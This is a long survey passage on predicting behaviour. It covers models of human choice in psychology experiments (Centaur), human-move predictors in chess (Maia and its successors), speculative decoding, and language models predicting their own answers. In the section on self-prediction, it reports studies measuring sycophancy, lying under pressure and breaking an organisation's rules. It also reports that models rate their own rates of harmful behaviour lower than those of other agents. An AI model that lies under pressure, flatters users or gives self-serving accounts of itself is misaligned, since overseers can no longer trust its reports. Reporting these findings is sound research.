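| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialized psychological models |
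|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%, and a score of 0.56 is equivalent to giving every actual choice 57%. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

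Centaur's scores also limit how complete those models can be. In the task with a new story, people made a series of choices between two options, and the story was about magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training data. Centaur improves on guessing by 0.693 − 0.51 = 0.183, so at least that much is predictable. The specialized model improves on guessing by 0.083, which is at most 45% of what is predictable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives a score of 0.588 for a model fitted to people doing this kind of task, which would raise the figure to 57%.

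The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialized models. Psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues used the same parameters for everyone. Centaur could still adapt to each person's habits using the transcript.

A large model may also be unnecessary to predict choices once someone has found the right rule. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model given the transcripts generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings, and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule predicted their choices less well than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted, and found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They changed the rule to a weighted average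 of the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability, which takes only simple arithmetic to apply. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new rule 71.7.

Computers can now look for such rules too. Oh and Gobet describe a system by Rmus and colleagues (2025) in which a language model writes short programs that predict people's choices. The programs did at least as well as Centaur and the best models designed by hand.

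### Does it read the task?

Xie and Zhu suspected that Centaur, like Shannon's machine, predicted people's choices mainly from their earlier ones. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), they report that Centaur still beat specialized models in some tasks when they removed the task from its input and left only the choices. In other tasks, it did worse than the specialized models when they removed the earlier choices.

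Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. It still beat the specialized models in all four when they deleted the instructions, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". When they left only the choices, it beat the specialized models in two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on statistical cues.

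But the instruction to answer "J" is a weak test of a predictor. The people in the transcripts didn't always press J, so a good predictor should have predicted that they would keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding had removed. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes an outside researcher, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought that four tasks didn't refute the wider research programme but did "shift the burden of proof." Centaur's developers hadn't answered Live Science's questions by publication.

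Oh and Gobet ran a broader test in 2026 with eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived in 27 experiments when they removed parts of the transcripts:

| What the model could read | Share of its advantage that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices, with what people saw and the results replaced by phrases like "some points" | −12% |
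| Choices and a list of the possible answers | −26% |

Removing the instructions did little harm to the models' predictions, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models did worse than guessing without the details of the task. Earlier choices alone were enough in the two tasks of this kind that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across tasks.

The negative figures understate how much one can learn from choices alone. A predictor with no useful information can always guess, so a model that does worse than guessing must be making confident but wrong predictions, perhaps because its training included no transcripts with so much removed. One would have to train a separate model on the choices alone to measure how much they reveal. The experiment does show that these models normally rely on what people saw and what happened to them.

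### One choice at a time or a whole session

Centaur usually predicts each choice after seeing all the earlier ones. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model can do this well and still be unable to predict a whole session. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. If she switches machines once and never switches back, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule has to generate the whole session from its own previous choices, it never switches.

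Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur such a task and fed its own choices back to it. In some runs it never switched after the change, and in others it seemed to choose at random. They had tested its step-by-step predictions in this task only on a simple learning model's choices, not on people's. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur didn't when it played on its own. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, it made far more errors than people do, and a specialized model predicted the next choice better than it did.

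Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the exploration task, and got a more favourable result. It earned about as many points as people did (54.1 compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two research groups measured different things, so Centaur may earn similar totals but explore at different times than people do. Predicting a whole session is also bound to be less accurate than predicting one choice, because even a perfect model of a person whose choices are partly random will soon choose differently from her and get different results.

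Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that successful prediction isn't explanation, and that Centaur behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. They also found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and note that its developers had toned down their claim to a unified model of cognition by the time they published. A predictor can be useful without working like a mind, but there is less reason to trust it in a new kind of experiment if it has human limits only where the training data showed them.

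### Small models and new experiments

In 2026, Oh and Gobet found that Centaur's size had little to do with its accuracy at predicting new people's choices in experiments it was trained on. They trained 14 models on Psych-101, and one with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, matched their copy of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Adding people to the training data also helped less and less. These results suggest that the models are close to the noise ceiling for these experiments, although a different training method might still improve on them.

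Larger models did better, however, in 18 experiments that weren't in the training data. Eight of the models scored between 0.788 and 1.033 in these experiments, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 in the familiar ones. Only three of the 14 models beat an ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters that had no training on experiments. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend small models for estimating the noise ceiling only in the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

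Centaur's developers have published further evidence that it works on new tasks, though they haven't replied to each criticism. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a larger collection with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks that Centaur hadn't seen, its training improved predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. Training that turns a language model into a useful assistant mostly made it worse at predicting people. Predictions worsened most in experiments on language and reasoning, perhaps because developers train assistants to give correct answers and people often give wrong ones.

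Binz and colleagues also told ordinary language models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and any available diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This hardly changed how well the models predicted individuals, even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour and so should have helped.

A person's behaviour in another experiment might reveal more about them than their age or education. Researchers can't test this with Psych-101 or Psych-201, as Oh and Gobet point out, because they can't follow anyone in them from one experiment to another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict what a person will do in one experiment from a description of a different experiment and what the same person did in it. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model called Chiron that combines such choices with personal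 writing and psychological questionnaires. Its data come from 288,307 records of individuals and include 1.4 million decisions.

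## Records of human chess

People play more than a million games a day on the chess website Lichess, which records every move along with the players' ratings and the time on their clocks. Researchers can use these records to test predictions of choices that people made outside the laboratory, at every level of skill, in positions too complicated to solve exactly.

### A network that learned from people

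McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a network called Maia to predict the move a person will play. Maia's design is based on the chess engine Leela's, but Maia was trained on human games instead of games the engine played against itself. It takes the current position and the last few moves as input and predicts a move without any search. Each of its nine versions was trained on 12 million games by players in one 100-point rating range, with the lowest range starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900.

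For each range, the researchers tested the versions on about 500,000 new positions. They excluded each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. They ran the same test on Leela at several stages of its training and on Stockfish with its search depth limited.

| Predictor | Best match rate | Rating of the players it matched best |
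|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Every version of Maia predicted people's moves more accurately than every engine in all nine rating ranges. An engine that plays far better than people often chooses moves whose advantages appear only after calculations that a person wouldn't do.

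The versions of Stockfish that searched deepest were the best at predicting players of almost every level. This is probably because strong and weak players make many of the same good moves but different mistakes. All the models matched people's good moves more often than their bad ones. An engine weakened by a shallower search finds fewer of the good moves, and its mistakes are usually not the ones people make. Maia was better than Leela even at predicting serious mistakes.

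### Maia's successors

The nine versions of Maia sometimes make inconsistent predictions, such as that players at one level will find the right move, slightly better players will miss it, and still better players will find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings into account. Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of randomly sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

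Maia-2 uses only the current position, but earlier moves can show what a player is planning. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie, which processes the whole game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 with the same design as their network for imitating Leela's search, which outplayed earlier ones. Maia-3 takes as input the current position and the previous seven. They compared the models on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game.

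| Model | Parameters | Search | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | No | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | No | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 92 million | No | 51.6% |

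A more recent model, *Otter* (2026), also uses the players' clocks. It correctly predicts 55.23% of moves, while a version given only the position predicts 47.61%. The researchers didn't test Otter on the same games as Maia-3, so these figures don't show which model is better.

### Whether search helps

Exploring a few continuations before naming a move lowered the original Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) let Maia explore 50 continuations and varied how the search balanced choosing winning moves with staying close to the moves Maia expects from people. They found that the effect of search depends on this balance.

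| Players' rating | No search | Best balance | Most weight on winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

A little search therefore improves predictions, more so for better players. Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, and its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times. This search improved its predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher.

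*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3 with Stockfish. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probability, and a small network uses the evaluations to adjust those probabilities. This made little difference for players rated between 2500 and 2800, but in blitz games by players rated above 3000 it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was greatest when Maia-3's most probable move was a tactical mistake and the player found Stockfish's top-ranked move instead.

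Top players study with engines, so they might have memorized the engine's moves. To test this, Carlson repeated the experiment with Go. Professionals had no strong Go programs to study with in 2014 and 2015, but search improved predictions of their moves in games from those years by about as much as in games from 2025. Search didn't improve predictions of amateurs' moves. Maia-3 was also trained on few games by players rated above 2600, so better training data might reduce the need for search. But when Carlson trained the small network on games by top players without Stockfish's evaluations, it gave the moves people played only about half a percent more probability than Maia-3 did.

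The predictor doesn't need to search every position. Carlson found that one can partly predict where a search will be useful. The model kept 82% of the improvement with half as much computation by searching well-chosen positions.

### Inferring how far a player looked ahead

A player who misses a winning move may not have looked far enough ahead, or may have seen the right line and misjudged it. Many models of imperfect choice treat both kinds of error as random noise. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) instead estimate how much search best explains a group's choices. They first tested this on simulated agents that looked different distances ahead in a maze. Their method predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a model that treated errors as noise.

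A search of 100 steps includes all the shorter searches, so one can run it once, record the move it would have chosen after each step, and compare all of these moves with the ones people played.

In chess, the estimated amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, but the predictions improved only slightly. A small network without search matched 42.06% of moves. Adding the same amount of search for every player raised this to 43.64%, and estimating the amount for each rating group raised it to 44.17%.

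These estimates assume that people search roughly as the program does. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea in a simpler game, where players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Its model scores positions by counting certain patterns of pieces, explores the most promising lines first and sometimes leaves out a pattern. The model predicted 40.8% of people's moves, and people tended to look at the squares in its search.

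Thirty people then played this game over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, and their ratings rose by 90 points in total. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes a long debate among psychologists over whether experts mainly recognize patterns or look further ahead. Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players. The newer result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because people who have practised a simple game for a few sessions may improve in different ways from chess players with decades of experience. The model's estimate that people plan four to six moves ahead is also higher than what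 they report, and the model treats the later moves as only loosely planned.

### Whether better players cost more to predict

Carlson compared two sizes of Maia-3 on the same positions:

| Players' rating | 23 million parameters | 79 million parameters | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 51.9% | 52.1% | 0.2 |
| 1500–1800 | 54.6% | 55.1% | 0.5 |
| 2100–2300 | 56.8% | 58.8% | 2.0 |
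| 2500–2800 | 58.8% | 61.2% | 2.4 |
| Above 2800 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 1.2 |

The larger network hardly improves predictions of weak players' moves but helps noticeably with those of strong players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak play is simple but inconsistent, so even a small network comes close to the noise ceiling, which seems to be around 50% for these players. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to work out.

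Predicting a strong player with a given accuracy doesn't necessarily take more computation than predicting a weak one. The smaller network predicts players rated 2500 to 2800 better than the larger one predicts players rated 900 to 1200. Predicting stronger players takes more computation only if the predictor has to come as close as possible to the noise ceiling. For the very best players, getting that close currently takes a search engine as well as a network. By Vinge's argument, anyone who could predict all of these players' moves could also play as well as they do.

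### Predicting who wins

Predicting the result of a game takes far less computation than predicting its moves. In the Elo system, a player with rating $R_A$ has an expected score against a player with rating $R_B$ of

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If Ann is rated 1700 and Ben 1500, her expected score is $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76. If Ben is also 200 points ahead of Carl, Ann's expected score against Carl is about 0.91, even if the two have never met. After each game, the system raises a player's rating if they scored more than expected and lowers it if they scored less.

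The forecast takes one subtraction and a short formula because the ratings already summarize the players' earlier results. But it gives no information about how Ann will win, and if the ratings are equal, it doesn't favour either player. Predicting the moves is much harder. If a model predicts 57% of moves correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all 40 of a player's moves right in about one game in six billion, even if it sees each position as it arises.

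Once a game is under way, the position helps to predict the result. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie's estimates of who would win, made without search, correlated with the results about as strongly as Stockfish's did after it searched a million positions. Allie's estimates also used the players' ratings, which gave them an advantage.

### What the match rate leaves out

Published match rates don't describe whole games if the test leaves out openings and hurried moves. But if the test includes openings, a model may do well by remembering them. In Carlson's data for players rated above 3000, 23% of the test moves were ones the same player had made in the same position in the training data. Leaving these moves out hardly changed the benefit of search.

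Accounts run by engines or flagged for breaking the site's rules, for example by cheating, made up between 76% and 98% of the data for ratings above 3000 before Carlson removed them. Any remaining cheats would make engines look better at predicting people than they are, but they can't explain the results for Go professionals in 2014 and 2015.

Players with the same rating also differ from each other. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that adapting Maia-2 to individual players raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%. According to Carlson, earlier researchers gained 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games by each player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the noise ceiling also limits models of individual players, especially amateurs.

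The match rate also gives every move equal weight, although a few moves may decide the game. Allie matches 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it, but the two versions played at very different strengths against people rated about 2500. The version without search performed like a 2260-rated player, even though it always chose the move it gave the highest probability. The version with search performed like a 2528-rated player. By the Elo formula, their expected scores against a 2500-rated opponent are 20% and 54%.

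## Tests of language models predicting themselves and each other

Small language models routinely predict what large ones will write, because correct predictions let the large model produce text faster. Researchers have also tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, and whether an observer can predict a model's answer before the model finishes reasoning.

### Small models that draft for large ones

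Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large model normally needs one pass through its network to write each token. But it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass, which takes little longer than writing one, because most of the time goes into reading the model's parameters from memory. In speculative decoding, a drafter that needs little compute proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass.

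In an example from *Vegas* (2026), the drafter proposes "The cat sit". The large model accepts "The" and "cat" but replaces "sit" with "sat", and the drafter continues from there. If the large model accepts the whole draft, the pass that checked it also produces one extra token.

Models usually pick words at random according to their probabilities, so even two copies of the same model often pick different words. The acceptance rule therefore compares probabilities. Suppose the drafter proposes a word x to which it gives probability d(x), and the large model gives it probability p(x). As Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, explain, the large model accepts the word with probability

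$$\min\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{d(x)}\right)$$

After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the words that the drafter underrated, in proportion to p − d.

For example, suppose the large model gives "sat" a probability of 70% and "slept" 30%, while the drafter gives each 50%. The large model always accepts "sat", and accepts "slept" with probability 0.3/0.5 = 60%. The drafter proposes "slept" half the time, so the large model rejects the proposal 20% of the time, and always replaces it with "sat". The final text therefore contains "sat" 50% + 20% = 70% of the time, the same as if the large model had written it alone.

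In this example, the large model accepts 80% of the drafted words, although no predictor could guess its word correctly more than 70% of the time. Acceptance rates therefore aren't comparable with the match rates of chess predictors. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) notes that if the two models' probabilities are identical, the large model accepts every draft, however random the text is.

If each of k drafted tokens has the same probability α of acceptance, the expected number of tokens per pass is

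$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

according to *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). With α = 0.8, drafting four tokens yields 3.4 per pass, and drafting eight yields only 4.3, because one rejection wastes the rest of the draft.

*When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of drafter, trained on the same data, on ten benchmarks. With a drafter called DCore, a large model with 8 billion parameters produced 4.7 tokens per pass and wrote 3.2 times as fast. By the formula, 4.7 tokens per pass corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 80%.

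### Why easy words matter most

Much of any text is easy to predict. For example, almost any model would predict "fact" after "as a matter of". Zhou and colleagues measured the large model's uncertainty about each token by entropy, which is high when many tokens have a substantial probability. Accepted tokens tended to have lower entropy than the rejected token that ended the run. DCore yielded 6.05 tokens per pass on the five most predictable benchmarks and 3.37 on the other five, which correspond to acceptance rates of about 85% and 70%.

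This difference arose partly because the drafters always proposed their most probable token, while the large model sampled tokens according to its probabilities. If the large model gives the proposed token a probability of 40%, it accepts that token only 40% of the time, even if the drafter's probabilities match its own exactly.

Entropy only partly explains acceptance. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) found only a weak link between the two when a separate model with 1.1 billion parameters drafted for one with 7 billion. Chat had the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate, and was the only kind of text where the large model consistently accepted more than one drafted token per step. A drafter may do well on uncertain text if its training has given it probabilities similar to the large model's.

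Speculative decoding saves time but usually not computation, because the large model still has to process every token it outputs, plus any drafted tokens it rejects. This matters on a busy server, where other requests need the same processors. Zhou and colleagues found that with 64 requests at once, most drafters still made the model 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast if it checked up to 8 tokens per pass, but hardly helped if it checked up to 16.

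### Models that predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict their own behavior, such as the second letter of their answer to a certain prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave them the prompt itself to see what they actually answered.

GPT-4o initially predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, about as often as it would have by always guessing the most common answer. After the researchers trained it on examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose to 49.4%. To test whether it had learned anything an outsider couldn't, they trained Llama 3.1 70B on the same examples, and repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

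| Predictor | Accuracy at predicting GPT-4o | Accuracy at predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% | 48.5% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, so general ability alone doesn't explain the advantage. More training examples didn't close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a third model, without any questions about its new behaviour. Its self-predictions then matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time.

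*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does only because the two were trained differently, without any introspection. Testing both directions doesn't rule this out, since the difference in training could make each model equally bad at predicting the other. The experiment with changed behaviour is harder to explain this way.

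Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would be a form of re-running and would take about as much computation as answering. It would also explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, because they would have to write the whole text internally before giving the first word of their reply.

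### Models that predict their own habits

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in a given way across many prompts. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking an organisation's rules. In a test of sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected, then asked the model to predict these rates.

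The researchers scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship. They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared the results with other predictors.

| What the predictor knew | Model's prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general | Another predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
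| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of what other models predicted about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 (a different model acting as an outside analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of what other models predicted about themselves) |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The average of the other models' measured rates was a more accurate predictor than any of these answers, with a correlation of 0.53.

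Averages have an advantage because individual errors tend to cancel out, so Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions, made with the exact questions, with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for that of other models, so there was almost no sign that the predictions were specific to the model making them.

This wasn't because all the models behaved alike. The share of reliable variation that was specific to individual models was only about 4% in a test of academic knowledge, where the same subjects are hard for every model, but about 97% in tests of whether agents follow policies. Another reason the policy tests are hard to predict is that the models saw only how each task began, not the long interaction that followed.

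Models consistently predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they were given a description of the situation and 9 points when they were given the exact questions.

The largest models weren't detectably better at predicting themselves, though the data can't rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar think that models have learned from text about AI assistants how assistants usually behave, and that their training doesn't reward them for learning how they differ from other assistants.

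### Why the two studies disagree

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict single answers. Most of the models in *Strangers to Themselves* had no such training and had to predict rates, so Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. Training on single prompts made the models better at predicting single answers, as Binder and colleagues had found, but not at predicting rates. Training on rates improved the same kind of prediction but did not transfer broadly.

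Training the models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave. This change was a side effect of the training, whereas the contrary program in the diagonal argument uses a forecast of its choice to do the opposite.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a single answer because the computation that produces it also takes place when the model reads the question. The model does not compute its rate over hundreds of prompts in any single pass. To find that rate, it would have to simulate its answers one by one and count them, or have learned the rate beforehand.

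One of Binder and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They had Llama and GPT-4o predict whether Llama would change its answer if a user said "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. To make this prediction by simulating itself, Llama would have to work out its first answer, imagine the objection and work out its second answer. Neither study shows directly that models simulate themselves, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

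### Predicting decisions from an inferred belief

Asking a model about the world may reveal more about what it will do than asking about its own habits. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models descriptions of patients, transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and plans for social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions about one unknown fact, such as whether the patient had kidney disease. The model had to estimate how likely the fact was in three of the questions and make a decision, such as whether to test the patient, in the other thirteen.

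They then tried to explain all 16 answers by a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where P is the probability of a yes, and α and β are constants estimated for each question. If β is large, the model says yes almost whenever its belief is above some threshold. The researchers estimated z from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group.

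For the most capable models, these predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. For the best models, predictions from a single stated probability kept over 90% of the above-chance performance of predictions from all the other answers.

More capable models also more closely followed instructions about when to act. The researchers described the same decision in three ways: test the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, accept a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test. An agent that maximizes expected value would treat all three alike. The strongest models nearly did, while weaker ones often required more certainty to accept the bet.

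The comparison may make some weaker models look better than they are, because the researchers kept only cases where a model answered all 16 questions in the required format. This excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

A model's belief can also depend on how its reasoning goes on a particular run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for several probabilities after each run. About half the variation between the probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning. Asking a particular copy of a model therefore helps to predict what that copy will decide.

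An observer can ask a language model what it believes about a new situation, which a record of its past behaviour may not reveal. The model's answer contains its diagnosis, so the observer only has to work out which decision follows. The strongest models may therefore be the easiest to predict this way, even if their diagnoses are the hardest to reproduce.

### How a decision settles

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's decisions develop as it reasons. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a direction immediately, which gave them a probability for each of the four directions.

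The direction the model finally chose had an average probability of 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92% in the last quarter. Okcu and colleagues define the commitment point as the moment after which the model's preferred direction never changes. On average, the preference changed six times before that point, and the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model also stated a decision in its reasoning, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens.

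This doesn't mean an observer could safely stop halfway, because one can identify the commitment point only afterwards, by checking that the decision didn't change later. The decision also became firmer gradually, without a sudden jump at that point.

Later text could still change the decision. The researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second-favourite direction was correct. The model switched to that direction in every case where the one it would otherwise have chosen had a probability below 70% at that point, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. These figures exclude cases where the model would have chosen the suggested direction anyway.

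Better knowledge of the grid explained few of the changes. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred direction coincided with a change in whether one of the model's answers about its surroundings was correct. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still tried to walk through it. A predictor that knew what the model believed about the grid would still have mispredicted those moves if it assumed the model would act sensibly.

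### Reading an answer before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the final answers of two large reasoning models before the models finished reasoning. They used a probe, a small program trained to read the answer from the model's internal numbers. They also made the model answer early, and asked another model to look for an answer in the text written so far.

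The result depended on the questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the early answers were often right at the start, before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually. On MMLU, larger models' answers could also be read earlier than smaller models'.

For 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe's confidence in one answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. Much of the reasoning on these questions was probably unnecessary for choosing the answer. A prediction based on the model's initial preference would have been wrong in another case, where the model first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2 but switched once its reasoning took into account that the question was about Python 3.

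A program can stop the reasoning when the probe's confidence reaches a set threshold. For DeepSeek-R1, a 95% threshold on MMLU cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. An 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond cut token use by half and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Other studies found that more of the reasoning mattered. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that steps influenced the answer until about 85% of the way through school mathematics problems and until 70% to 100% of the way through some logic problems. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that models usually have no clear guess until they settle on their final answer, and that later steps seem to have no effect on it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that a model's internal numbers generally contain little information about the reasoning still to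 come.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes tell whether a model would use an external tool before the model wrote any reasoning. Changing the internal numbers associated with that decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model's reasoning then often justified the new decision.

It can also be easier to predict whether a model will succeed than what it will answer. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the first few tokens of reasoning contain information about whether the solution will be correct. A predictor could use that information without knowing the solution, just as you can predict who will win a chess game without knowing the moves.

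A successful probe may be detecting a model's next word rather than a settled choice. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes at moments in a puzzle when a model was about to mention a wrong answer. One probe identified the answer it was about to mention 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to identify the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

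However, when Han and colleagues tested a different model on MMLU, the final answer was much easier to read than the next answer the model would mention. This experiment was more like Boppana and colleagues', so the answers read early on MMLU probably reflect more than the words the model is about to write.

Unfinished reasoning can also predict the wording of long answers. Valluri and colleagues had a model draft its final answer while it was still reasoning. Once the reasoning was finished, the model checked the draft using the rule for speculative decoding. This reduced the total time by up to 24.1% on tasks such as programming, but the parallel drafting required extra computation.

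### What the predictions cost

Many of these predictors rely on computation that the large model has already done. The drafters that Zhou and colleagues tested use its internal numbers, as do the probes. Smolin and Wilder's method needs the model to reason and give at least one answer. The prediction takes little computation, but someone starting from the original question would also have to run the large model. On MMLU, for example, DeepSeek-R1 still generated about a third of its usual tokens when it was stopped early.

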